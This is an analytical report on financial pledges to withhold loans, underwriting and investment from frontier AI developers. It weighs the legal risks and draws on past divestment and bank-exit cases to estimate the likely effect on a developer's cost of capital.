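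Competition law is more permissive of joint pledges in Europe than in the United States, but joint boycotts can still be illegal there. *Guilt by (Climate) Association* (Hanawalt and Fitch, 2026) reports that enforcers in most advanced economies have endorsed some cooperation between competitors on sustainability, but American enforcers have not. Nobody has tested whether a joint pledge on AI safety would qualify as this kind of cooperation.

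Some European countries require investors to refuse to finance the production of cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small bombs. More than 100 countries have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons and forbids members to assist in making them. Governments disagree about whether financing counts as assistance, and several have settled the question in national law.

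| Law | Financing it bans | Does it cover underwriting? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Loans, bank guarantees, and buying the maker's securities for the bank's own account | Not by name; plausibly a firm commitment, in which the bank buys the issue, but not a best-efforts sale |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Loans, private stakes, and transactions to acquire or offer the maker's securities | Not by name, but offering securities seems to include it |
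| Switzerland, 2013 | Loans and similar support for making the weapons; buying shares or bonds if the aim is to get round that ban | Not by name, and probably only in cases of evasion |

Even laws meant to stop the financing of a weapon have left it unclear whether they cover underwriting. Belgium also exempts funds that track an index, and the Netherlands exempts them if companies involved with the weapon make up only a small proportion of the index.

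A statute that bans an investment solves the competition-law problem, because banks that obey it are not making an agreement with each other. It also protects trustees, because refusing an illegal investment is not disloyal to members. No country has a comparable law on frontier AI developers, so any refusal to finance them is still voluntary.

### Safer and riskier AI pledges

The table rates some possible pledges under American law as it stood in early December 2026.

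| Pledge | Competition law | Duty to savers | Fair-access rules and political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank declines individual deals on written credit criteria | Low risk | Does not apply | Low risk |
| A bank alone refuses all frontier developers as too dangerous | Low risk | Does not apply | High; may break some state laws |
| Several banks publish the same pledge on the same day | High if they discussed it; moderate otherwise | Does not apply | High |
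| A pledge takes effect once ten banks have signed | Very high | Does not apply | High |
| A company pension plan refuses a developer's shares over price or control | Low risk | Low if it documents its analysis | Low risk |
| The same plan refuses on grounds of conscience | Low risk | High | Moderate |
| A foundation refuses to invest its own endowment | Low risk | Usually low | Low risk |
| Large shareholders jointly press developers to train fewer models | High | High if their aim is not financial | High |

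The pledges that carry the least legal and political risk tend to be the least useful to someone worried about AI. A bank that turns down deals on credit grounds has to accept them again when the developer's finances improve, even if the developer's models are dangerous. A bank that refuses deals because of the danger should decide on its own and expect political trouble. It can reduce that risk by refusing both lending and underwriting but keeping ordinary accounts and payments open, since officials find it easiest to attack a bank that closes a lawful company's account.

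A European pension fund with a mandate from its members can make the strongest pledge with the least legal risk. Several Danish funds have already refused to invest in SpaceX, but European funds supply only a small part of the money American developers raise.

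## What happened to companies that lost capital in other sectors

Coal companies borrowed less and closed power plants sooner after many of their banks adopted policies against financing coal. In the 2010s some American banks cut off gun dealers, tobacco sellers and other lawful but controversial businesses, and most of those businesses borrowed elsewhere. Investors who sold shares in protest have rarely hurt a company's finances directly, because other investors bought the shares, but the publicity may have done more damage than the sales.

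### Coal companies and their banks

The most detailed evidence on a withdrawal by banks comes from Green and Vallee's *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024). They collected 126 policy statements on coal that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021. They then studied the borrowing of 486 companies, which together mine about 75% of the world's coal and own 76% of its coal-fired power capacity. Their records cover 7,023 loans and 12,886 bonds.

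Because the policies varied so much, Green and Vallee drew up 14 typical deals, such as project finance for an existing client's new power plant, and counted how many each policy would ban. At its strictest, Barclays' policy bans 93% of the deals, while the policy of MUFG, a Japanese bank, bans 14%. Wells Fargo promised to reduce its credit exposure to coal miners but also to keep supporting existing clients with "capital markets expertise" (help with selling shares and bonds). In Green and Vallee's scoring, that policy bans only finance for mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away a summit to reach the coal.

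They then worked out how exposed each coal company was to these policies:

> Exposure = the sum, over all the company's banks, of (the bank's share of the company's financing in 2009–2013) × (the strength of the bank's policy that year)

If a company raised 60% of its debt through a bank whose policy now bans 90% of the typical deals, and the rest through a bank with no policy, its exposure is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Companies in the study chose their banks years before the policies existed, so the policies could not have influenced their choice. Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country and year, so a national carbon tax or a fall in the local price of gas should not explain the differences they found.

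A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies in the sample) borrowed about 20% less a year. Green and Vallee put the drop at about 15% in figures from September 2024. In the earlier estimates, small companies and those that depended heavily on coal cut their borrowing by about a third, while there was no clear effect on large companies. The drop came mainly from companies that raised no debt in a given year.

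The exposed companies found few replacements for the capital they lost. They did not borrow noticeably more from banks without coal policies, and they did not sell more shares. Their borrowing from lenders other than banks rose slightly in the September figures, but the rise is barely statistically significant. Kevin Ball, chief financial officer of the Australian producer Whitehaven Coal, called the company's banking relationships "strong" in 2020. By 2023 he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

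Green and Vallee also describe what happened when the American company CONSOL Energy renewed its $400 million revolving credit facility. Nine of its 14 lenders left, including Citibank, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, withdrawing about $282 million of commitments. Four of the remaining five raised their commitments by a total of $39 million, and five new lenders, most of them small regional banks, added $103 million. This replaced about half of what CONSOL had lost and left it with a $260 million facility.

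The policies also seem to have affected power plants. After 2015, a generating unit was 41% more likely to close in any given year if its owner's exposure was one standard deviation higher. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions, not counting emissions from the power sources that replaced the closed plants. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates 0.62 gigaton, roughly what the world's coal plants emit in three weeks.

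The evidence mostly suggests that the banks did not write strict policies because their coal clients were already shrinking. Companies with high exposure had not been borrowing less before the policies, and a company that dealt with several banks in the same year raised less from those with strict policies than from the others. However, five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate, so anything unusual about their clients could distort it.

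Green and Vallee added loans and bonds together, partly because most of the policies restricted both. Their results therefore don't show what a promise not to lend would have achieved alone. Anyone who cites the coal study in support of a pledge should check that the pledge covers underwriting too.

Coal companies as a group can still raise money. Commercial banks supplied them with more than $385 billion in the three years after the Glasgow climate summit of November 2021, according to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025), and the amounts were rising again. Much of the industry is in Asia, where fewer banks have strict policies. This is consistent with Green and Vallee, who compared companies with one another, because borrowing can fall at companies with strict banks while the industry's total rises.

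Bank policies that covered only mountaintop removal mining achieved much less. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) used differences in when banks adopted these policies to estimate their effect, and found no meaningful change in average lending to the mining companies or in the amount of mining. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks operating in the affected states were more likely to cut their lending. Haushalter and colleagues think that banks announced the policies under pressure and to improve their green credentials. The number of banks that have adopted a pledge is therefore poor evidence that a company has lost any funding.

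### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop certain lawful businesses, among them sellers of firearms, tobacco and pornography, online gambling sites and dating services. Between February and August of that year the department issued 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. The official aim was to prevent fraud, but members of Congress accused officials of intimidating banks into dropping lawful customers. The department ended the operation in August 2017.

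Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues used the operation as a natural experiment in *Defunding Controversial Industries* (2024). They identified 11 targeted banking groups, including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, from court documents and an expert witness report, and compared them with other large banks that lent to the same industries. Before the operation, the targeted and untargeted banks had been similar in size, profitability and lending to those industries, so the choice of targets was probably close to random. Studies of voluntary pledges lack this advantage because the banks decide for themselves whether to take part.

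The data came from confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million and covered 5,670 companies between 2012 and 2016. As the government wanted, the targeted banks cut the credit they had committed to affected companies, by 4.6% on average and by 9.5% for companies with less than $250 million in assets. The chance that an affected company would lose a targeted bank as a lender in the next quarter also rose sharply, by 4.5 percentage points.

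The companies turned to untargeted banks, opening new relationships with them 74% more often than usual and keeping the ones they already had. Their total credit, the interest margin they paid, their profits and their investment did not change measurably. But small companies had to accept somewhat shorter loans and pledge collateral more often. Those already deep in debt got modestly less credit, while large, profitable companies arranged more than before, possibly as insurance against losing another bank.

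The records leave out small banks and non-bank lenders, but the companies' ratio of total debt to assets did not change either, so a large hidden loss of credit is unlikely. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only non-financial companies, which excludes payday lenders, a main target of Operation Choke Point. It therefore can't rule out that the operation seriously harmed those lenders.

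### Why coal companies had more trouble finding other lenders

Much of the difference comes from the share of lenders that left. The banks that adopted coal policies had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt, and the biggest banks tended to adopt the strictest policies. Operation Choke Point also affected some very large banks, but others remained free to take on the customers they had dropped. According to the University of Rochester's account of the research, the team believes such restrictions work only if they are broad and coordinated. Coordination among banks also creates the greatest risk under American competition law.

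The companies also needed very different amounts of money. The median company in the Choke Point study had $3.9 million of committed credit, which one medium-sized bank could replace with a single loan. CONSOL needed $400 million, and no bank that joined its facility contributed more than $35 million. Loans to mines and power plants also take years to repay, so a new bank has to learn a lot about the business before it commits, and coal companies relied on banks that had already done this work.

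Large companies coped better in both studies. They usually have more banks to choose from, and some coal companies could raise money for other parts of their business, which many of the policies allowed.

The two cases also differed over bonds. Coal policies usually covered bond underwriting, so a company that lost a bank's loans also lost the bank's help selling bonds. Operation Choke Point affected banking relationships but left the bond market open. That probably made little difference, because only about a tenth of the affected companies were listed on a stock exchange and most were too small to sell bonds. Neither study covers a large company that loses its bank loans but can still sell bonds, which is the situation a promise not to lend would create.

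### Selling shares in protest

The campaign against apartheid in the 1980s is the usual model for later divestment campaigns. American universities, churches and public pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and many companies left the country. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) looked for effects on share prices using an event study, which compares how a share's price moved around the date of some news with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market. They examined ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

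"The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets ..." (1999) found that the boycott had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. The paper's explanation was that South Africa made up too small a part of these companies' business. A boycott of shares in a large, diversified company may be too weak to affect its share price noticeably. The result doesn't prove that the boycott failed politically, since its organisers wanted to isolate the South African government, not lower American manufacturers' share prices.

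Lenders had a much more visible effect. In July 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and by September the South African government had frozen repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt. Chase acted mainly because the country was becoming a bad risk, not because of an ethical pledge. But ending the loans forced the borrowers to find cash, which a sale of shares does not do.

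A later campaign against companies operating in Sudan seems to have affected share prices more. *When Does a Stock Boycott Work?*, a study of the campaign, compared how intensely activists targeted different companies up to 2012. Companies targeted more intensely tended to have fewer investors and lower share prices. Annual reports also showed some changes in the companies' policies and activities in Sudan. Activists may have concentrated on companies that were already in trouble, so the link with prices is weaker evidence of the campaign's effect than the changes in conduct.

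### Whether costlier capital makes a company behave worse

Even if a boycott makes capital more expensive, the company may respond by doing more harm. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) used greenhouse gas emissions to measure what they call impact elasticity, the change in a company's environmental impact when its cost of capital changes.

Their explanation depends on timing. Cleaner production usually needs investment now and pays off later, while a company can get cash quickly by continuing to pollute. Suppose a manufacturer can choose a dirty project that pays $100 million after one year or an equally expensive clean one that pays $121 million after three. If investors require a return of 8% a year, the dirty project is worth $92.6 million today and the clean one $96.1 million, so the company chooses the clean one. If investors require 12%, the values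 fall to $89.3 million and $86.1 million, and the company chooses the dirty one.

Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into five groups by emissions. Companies in the dirtiest group emitted, on average, 261 times as much as similar-sized companies in the cleanest. Dirty companies' emissions per unit of output fell when their finances improved and rose when they came close to financial distress. Clean companies' emissions hardly changed in either case. As an example, Hartzmark and Shue compare Travelers, an insurer that emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier that emitted 5.1 million. Eliminating Travelers' emissions would save less carbon than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta.

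Good years differ from bad ones in many ways besides the cost of capital, so Hartzmark and Shue used three tests to try to isolate its effect. They estimated the return investors demanded from each company. They checked whether good news for an industry helped its most indebted companies more, since those companies' borrowing costs should fall furthest. They also looked at periods when investors especially wanted dividends, which makes capital cheaper for companies that pay high ones. All three tests gave the same result.

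These tests used ordinary changes in financing costs, not boycotts. Hartzmark and Shue assume that a company would react to costlier capital in the same way whatever caused it, and they don't claim that sustainable investing does more harm than good overall. A boycott can also give a company a reason to improve if investors promise to return once it does. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds mostly haven't given dirty companies that incentive, because the funds favour large percentage cuts in emissions over large absolute ones.

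Green and Vallee's coal study partly tests the danger that Hartzmark and Shue describe. It found that plants whose owners were more exposed to the loss of bank finance emitted less in total, but that their carbon intensity did not change. The loss of finance apparently closed some plants and reduced the use of others without making the remaining ones dirtier. But a coal plant has few ways to become much cleaner or dirtier, while a cement maker can choose between several production methods. The danger is greatest where a company can save money quickly by cutting back on safeguards.

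### Divestment as a public statement

*Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) argues that a divestment pledge is a public condemnation that can change what voters and governments think of an industry. Investors then expect stricter laws and pay less for the shares, even if hardly anyone has sold. The paper also argues that economists studying divestment have looked for the wrong effect.

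The main example in *Shareholders and Divestment Decisions*, by Becht and colleagues, is Ireland. On 12 July 2018 the Irish parliament passed a law requiring the country's sovereign wealth fund to sell its fossil-fuel shares. The fund owned shares in 38 fossil-fuel companies, worth €72 million in total. Becht and colleagues studied the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves and found that they lost 4.1% relative to the market, or about $21 billion, over a seven-day window. According to the paper, the fund owned shares in only 16 of the 40, worth about €11 million, so its sales were too small to explain the fall.

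But Ireland's law may not explain it either. If the window ran from one day before the news to five days after, as in Becht's slides, it included 11 July 2018, when Brent crude fell almost 7% after Libya reopened its export terminals. A fall in the oil price would hurt the same companies. It explains less well why shares in heavy emitters in general also fell by 1.7% relative to the market on the day the news spread most widely.

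The wider study is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one week. Becht and colleagues used Twitter data to find the days when news about divestment spread fastest. Around the 25 most viral days, the American companies that campaigners had targeted lost an average of 0.9% relative to the market over three days, a total of $87 billion. Other heavy emitters, such as cement makers, lost 0.2%, although almost nobody had pledged to sell their shares. Companies with top ratings for climate policy showed no significant change. Fear of stricter climate laws explains this pattern better than selling pressure does. Other climate news may also explain part of it, because people post more about divestment when the climate is already in the headlines.

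After passing its divestment law, Ireland committed to net-zero emissions and stopped issuing new licences for oil and gas exploration. Becht and colleagues say the law gave impetus to the net-zero commitment. It is hard to know how much, because the same shift in public opinion could have produced both the law and the commitment.

Some American states have passed laws against divestment, and Becht also asks why they would do so if it doesn't work. The laws suggest that the fossil-fuel industry and its political allies take divestment seriously. But politicians also legislate against things they find offensive or that make a good campaign issue, so the laws are better evidence of how divestment is perceived than of what it costs companies.

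*Exit or Voice?* (Saint-Jean, 2025) compared threats to sell with voting and engagement. It classified American mutual funds by what they held and how they voted, and found that engagement generally worked, especially when directors were up for re-election. An investor can combine the two approaches. The Church of England's investment arms pressed oil companies for years to align their plans with the Paris climate agreement. The Church Commissioners excluded 20 oil and gas majors in 2021 and another 11 companies, including Shell and BP, in 2023, and said they would reconsider any that met their criteria. The companies therefore knew what they would have to change to be reconsidered, an incentive that Hartzmark and Shue found missing elsewhere.

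### Private prisons after 2019

By the end of 2019, at least eight banks, including Barclays, had promised to stop financing private prison companies. The two largest, CoreCivic and GEO Group, had relied on these banks for credit lines and bond sales.

CoreCivic sold ten-year bonds in 2017 at an interest rate of 4.75%. In December 2019, after the banks' announcements, it took out a $250 million secured loan at roughly 6.3%, which was 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. In April 2021, the month Barclays abandoned the Alabama prison bonds, CoreCivic sold $450 million of five-year bonds at 8.25%. The 3.5-point increase over the 2017 rate added almost $16 million a year in interest on a sale of that size. Interest rates on risky American corporate bonds had generally fallen over the same period.

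GEO had a harder time refinancing. Some of its older bonds paid about 6%, but in 2022 it persuaded investors to exchange much of its debt for new debt that fell due later, including bonds paying 9.5% and 10.5%. In 2024 it replaced part of that debt with new bonds at 8.625% and 10.25%.

The banks' departure probably accounts for some of the increase, but not all. In January 2021 President Biden ordered the Justice Department not to renew its contracts with private prisons, which gave every lender a financial reason to worry. The December 2019 loan came before that order, so it is the best evidence of the banks' effect, although lenders already knew then that a Democrat might win the next election.

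The companies' prospects improved when government policy changed. President Trump cancelled Biden's order when he took office in January 2025, and that July Congress provided $45 billion for immigration detention, for which both companies are major contractors. The same month, GEO increased its credit line from $310 million to $450 million and got a lower interest margin. The banks' withdrawal made prisons more expensive to finance for several years, but neither company lost access to the bond market or left the business.

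### Companies that stopped making cluster munitions

Several manufacturers have left the cluster munitions business. Singapore Technologies Engineering announced in 2015 that it no longer made the weapons. The American company Textron said in 2016 that it would end production, and the South Korean group Hanwha gave up its cluster munitions business in 2020.

Investors had excluded all three companies at some point, and some European countries had made it illegal to finance producers. But lost capital was probably not the main reason they left. Textron blamed falling orders and difficulty getting political approval for exports. Governments are the only customers for these weapons, and the treaty had made many of them unwilling to buy. The weapons were also a small part of each company's sales, so by leaving, each gave up little revenue and made its shares acceptable to more investors. A company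 under pressure to abandon its main business would have much more to lose.

Hanwha transferred the business to a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, so its departure did not end production. Green and Vallee mention similar evidence from polluting industries, where companies under pressure sold their dirty plants, which polluted just as much under new owners. The stigma has also weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

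### Nuclear-weapon makers

Campaigners have had less success with nuclear weapons. Some large investors, including ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, exclude the companies that make them. ABP announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings. But in early 2025 the campaign groups ICAN and PAX still counted 260 financial institutions that were financing or investing in 24 such companies.

Companies that make nuclear weapons have little reason to fear a boycott. Most are large defence groups, such as Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, that also make aircraft, satellites and conventional weapons. Governments pay for the development of nuclear weapons as the work proceeds, so the makers need less outside capital for it than a coal company needs for a new power plant. These governments also consider the weapons essential and would be unlikely to let a supplier fail for lack of a loan. Since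 2022, many European investors have also loosened their limits on defence companies in general.

### The record by sector

| Sector | Capital withheld | Was underwriting covered? | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Bank loans and bond sales | Usually | Some regional banks; possibly a few non-bank lenders | Exposed companies borrowed about 15% to 20% less; their plants closed sooner |
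| Mountaintop-removal mining | Bank finance | At some banks, including Wells Fargo | Continued lending, since many banks did not cut back | No meaningful change in average lending or mining |
| Industries in Operation Choke Point | Loans and accounts at 11 banking groups | Not specifically | Other banks | No change in total credit for most; slightly less for small, indebted companies |
| Companies in South Africa, 1980s | Shares | No | Other investors | Little discernible effect on share prices |
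| Companies in Sudan | Shares | No | Other investors, though fewer of them | Lower share prices and some changes in conduct |
| Fossil fuels | Shares | Not by share sales | Other investors | Share prices fell around viral pledges; stricter climate laws followed, but the cause is uncertain |
| Private prisons | Bank loans, and bond sales at some banks | Disputed at Barclays | Other lenders and bond investors | Higher interest rates for several years, then recovery |
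| Cluster munitions | Shares and loans | Unclear in several national laws | New owners and government customers | Several makers left; some production continued under new owners |
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly shares, some loans | Varied | Government contracts and many willing investors | No visible shortage of finance |

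## Estimating the effect on an AI developer

A pledge costs an AI developer money if it has to sell its shares for less or pay more interest on its debt. By a rough estimate, either cost would be very small for Anthropic unless investors with a large part of the market's wealth refused to fund it. A few kinds of capital would be harder to replace, because only a handful of banks or lenders can supply them.

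### The effect on the share price

When some investors refuse a company's shares, the others have to hold more of them and will want a lower price. Buyers who pay less for the same future profits earn a higher return, which is what economists mean when they say that the company's cost of capital has risen. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, give a formula for the rise:

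> Extra return ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over a safe asset. Berk and van Binsbergen use 6%.
- V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- γ (gamma) is the fraction of all investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns of the targeted shares and those of the rest of the market. It equals 1 if the two always move together.

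The third term, γ/(1 − γ), is the fraction by which the remaining investors must increase their holdings of the targeted shares. If the abstainers have 10% of the wealth, the increase is a ninth. If they have half, the remaining investors must double their holdings.

The last term makes the effect smaller when the shares have close substitutes. An investor can make room for more Anthropic shares by selling other technology shares. If the two move almost in step, this swap barely changes the investor's risk, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade them. They need a reward only for the fraction of the risk that the swap can't offset, which is 1 − ρ². Berk and van Binsbergen measured a correlation of 0.93 between American companies that an ethical index includes and those it leaves out, which makes that fraction about 13.5%.

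Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that if investors holding 2% of wealth abstain from companies that make up 27% of the market, those companies' cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). They argue that abstainers would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

To apply the formula to AI, suppose that the targeted developers make up 5% of the market. Anthropic and SpaceX together sought valuations of about $3.3 trillion when they listed, which would be 5% of a $66 trillion market. A quarter of all American companies resembles the whole market more closely than a few AI companies do, so suppose also that the correlation is 0.8, a lower value that Berk and van Binsbergen tried.

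The short formula assumes that the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, but AI shares are probably more volatile. A fuller version multiplies the result by the ratio of the targeted shares' variance to the market's variance. If AI shares are twice as volatile as the market, the effect is four times as large.

| Wealth held by abstainers | γ/(1 − γ) | Extra return, same volatility as the market | Extra return, twice the volatility |
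|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.2 basis points | 0.9 basis points |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.2 basis points | 4.8 basis points |
| 50% | 1 | 10.8 basis points | 43 basis points |

If the definition of AI developers covered 20% of the market, every figure would be four times as large, because investors would have fewer other shares to swap.

Converting these percentages into money requires one more assumption. If most of a company's profits lie decades ahead, its share price might fall by about 30 times the rise in the required return. Anthropic sold $79.4 billion of new shares in its public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It would have raised about $290 million less if investors holding 10% of wealth had abstained and volatility had been ordinary, or about $10 billion less if investors holding half of wealth had abstained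 and volatility had been double that.

The formula probably understates the effect, because it assumes that all the remaining investors will buy more when the price drops, which index funds won't do. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025) modelled a market with many such passive investors and found a significantly larger effect than earlier estimates. Slides on an earlier version of the model, *The impact of green investors on stock prices*, describe a case in which 30% of investors gradually exclude the most polluting tenth of companies, 50% follow an index and only 20% choose their shares. The excluded companies' cost of capital rises by 20 basis points and their share price falls by 5.6%. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula would give roughly 3 to 9 basis points for a similar case.

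Even 20 basis points wouldn't stop a developer that expects large profits from its next AI model. Both models cover only investors who refuse to hold shares, so they can't be used to estimate what happens when a bank refuses to sell shares.

### The effect on interest payments

One extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its amended filing as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. At that rate, $100 million is about 13 hours of revenue.

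The extra interest is even smaller compared with Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power, which are about 9,000 times as large. Those commitments came to $900.9 billion in its later prospectus, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

But Anthropic might also have to borrow far more than $10 billion to meet those commitments. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was at an annual rate of about $68 billion. The table shows what higher interest rates would cost on three amounts of debt. The middle column is the combined size of the two chip-leasing vehicles, whose interest Anthropic pays indirectly through its rent. The last column is an upper limit, because Anthropic will pay for much of its computing from cash and revenue.

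| Extra interest | On $10 billion | On $98 billion | On $447.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $100 million a year | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2.75 points | $275 million | $2.7 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 3.5 points | $350 million | $3.4 billion | $15.7 billion |

The 2.75 points are the difference between two interest rates in the first chip vehicle. Its junior lenders, who depend on Anthropic's credit, charged 8.5%, while lenders with Broadcom's guarantee charged 5.75%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. Some of that gap exists because junior lenders are repaid last. The 3.5 points are the increase that the prison company CoreCivic paid after its banks withdrew, though politics probably accounted for part of that increase.

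A pledge by a few lenders would probably add much less than one percentage point to an AI developer's borrowing cost. The banks in Anthropic's credit facility charge only half a percentage point more if the company's credit rating is BBB- instead of A.

Anthropic also has little need to borrow soon. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and it expected another $104.8 billion from its share sales after costs. Together, these sums are more than three times the roughly $70 billion of commitments due within a year. A lending pledge that began in 2027 might have no visible effect until near the end of the decade, and then only if Anthropic's revenue had grown too slowly to cover its bills.

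### Who could replace the money

Cloud companies and chip makers are the most likely to replace investors who withhold capital, because they earn back some of what they invest when the developer buys their products. Seven of them bought Anthropic's $26 billion private placement. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Observer notes that Google's and AMD's purchases counted towards earlier commitments, so not all of this was extra money.

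Suppliers can charge a developer more for financing when it is financially weak. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet revenue conditions, adding $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

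Supplier money often comes with an obligation to use the supplier's equipment. Google and AMD tie some of their funding to Anthropic's leases or to the deployment of their chips. Anthropic told investors that IPO money could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources. If public investors refused, Anthropic might still get the money but lose some of that freedom.

Sovereign wealth funds can invest billions at a time, as Singapore's GIC did in Anthropic's private rounds. Private credit firms will also lend, but their loans are expensive. Junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals has traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). A pledge by the insurers and pension funds that supply these firms with capital could reduce such lending if it covered money invested through outside managers.

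Individual investors are the hardest group for a pledge to reach. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic offered its shares to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe. These investors can replace money that a pension fund withholds, but only through banks and brokers.

Anthropic's IPO would still have been covered without about 85% of its orders. Real demand was probably lower than total orders, because investors often request more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.

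### Where capital is hardest to replace

Few banks can lead an offering as large as Anthropic's. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley jointly led both the Anthropic and SpaceX offerings, and they guaranteed 41% of Anthropic's. If both had refused, the other 20 banks would have had to increase their commitments by about 70% on average. JPMorgan's would have risen from $8.1 billion to $13.8 billion. The other banks could probably have managed this, because they would have carried the risk only briefly.

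If JPMorgan and Citigroup had also refused, the remaining 18 banks would have had to guarantee more than two and a half times as much as they did. Anthropic might then have had to sell fewer shares or split the sale into stages.

A single bank's refusal would do very little. Khaleej Times reported that Anthropic told some of its underwriters to put no more than four bankers on the deal, and that they complained in private but stayed. Banks this eager for the work would quickly take over a rival's share. A refusal by all four of the largest banks might matter, but an agreement among them to refuse would be the riskiest kind under American competition law.

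Anthropic also has fewer alternatives in the bond market, at least for now. Bond managers expect the main agencies to rate it as junk, one or two notches below investment grade, and the junk market has fewer buyers, so each one matters more. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*, the American junk bond market is worth about $1.7 trillion and the investment-grade corporate bond market $8.6 trillion. Anthropic's commitments up to 2030 equal about 26% of the first market and 5% of the second.

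Investors can't withhold a better credit rating, because rating agencies base it on the company's finances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes the company will reach investment grade and wants to use debt in future, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. A pledge not to buy the company's bonds would therefore affect it most before an upgrade, and much less once it could borrow from the larger investment-grade market.

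Anthropic also depends on its suppliers being able to borrow. The Standard reports that the amended filing listed a risk to the company's contracted computing capacity if partners can't fund their chip purchases.

### Refusing capital or voting

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare refusing capital with voting. In their model, a company harms the public and could stop at a cost. Some investors are socially responsible, meaning they give at least a little weight to other people's welfare.

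Suppose a safer way of training models would cost a developer's shareholders $10 billion and spare the public $15 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $10,000, while society would gain $5 billion overall. That person will vote for the safer method even if they value a dollar of benefit to others at a thousandth of a cent. A founder with 2% of the company would lose $200 million, and would vote for it only if they valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than four cents.

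In the model, a majority of even slightly responsible shareholders can get the best result for society by voting. Refusing to invest works less well because it lowers the share price, which attracts investors who don't care about the harm. If 10% of investors divest, fewer than 10% of companies change. Investors also have a reason to let others make the sacrifice. But if most investors are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and refusing to invest is the better strategy, though it generally still falls short of the best result.

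The model assumes that shareholders get a binding vote, but outside shareholders at several AI developers couldn't win one. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Amazon and Google will own 28.4% of its stock between them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026), but in a class that generally carries no votes. Elon Musk has similar control at SpaceX. Broccardo and colleagues say that voting is infeasible where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, or where the company is private, as OpenAI still is.

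An investor who refuses to buy shares in a company with a controlling shareholder gives up little influence, but the refusal may also have little effect, because other buyers can replace the money. Voting is more likely to work at companies without a controlling shareholder, such as Microsoft.

Investors have more influence over a private company before they invest, because they can ask for conditions in the contract. But they can't demand much if the company doesn't need their money, as when others are eager to join the round.

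The model also leaves out how a public refusal to invest changes other people's views. Broccardo and colleagues think refusing does this better than shareholder voting, but warn that a campaign can succeed whether or not its goal is good for society. For an AI pledge, the publicity may well matter more than the change in the share price.

### Less cautious owners and rivals

Critics of pledges argue that if only cautious investors refuse to invest, developers end up with less cautious owners. Berk and van Binsbergen make this point about divestment in general, arguing that people who sell for ethical reasons probably care more about the harm than those who buy from them. If pension funds that worry about AI safety sold their stakes in Anthropic, chip makers that profit when it trains bigger models might own a larger share of it.

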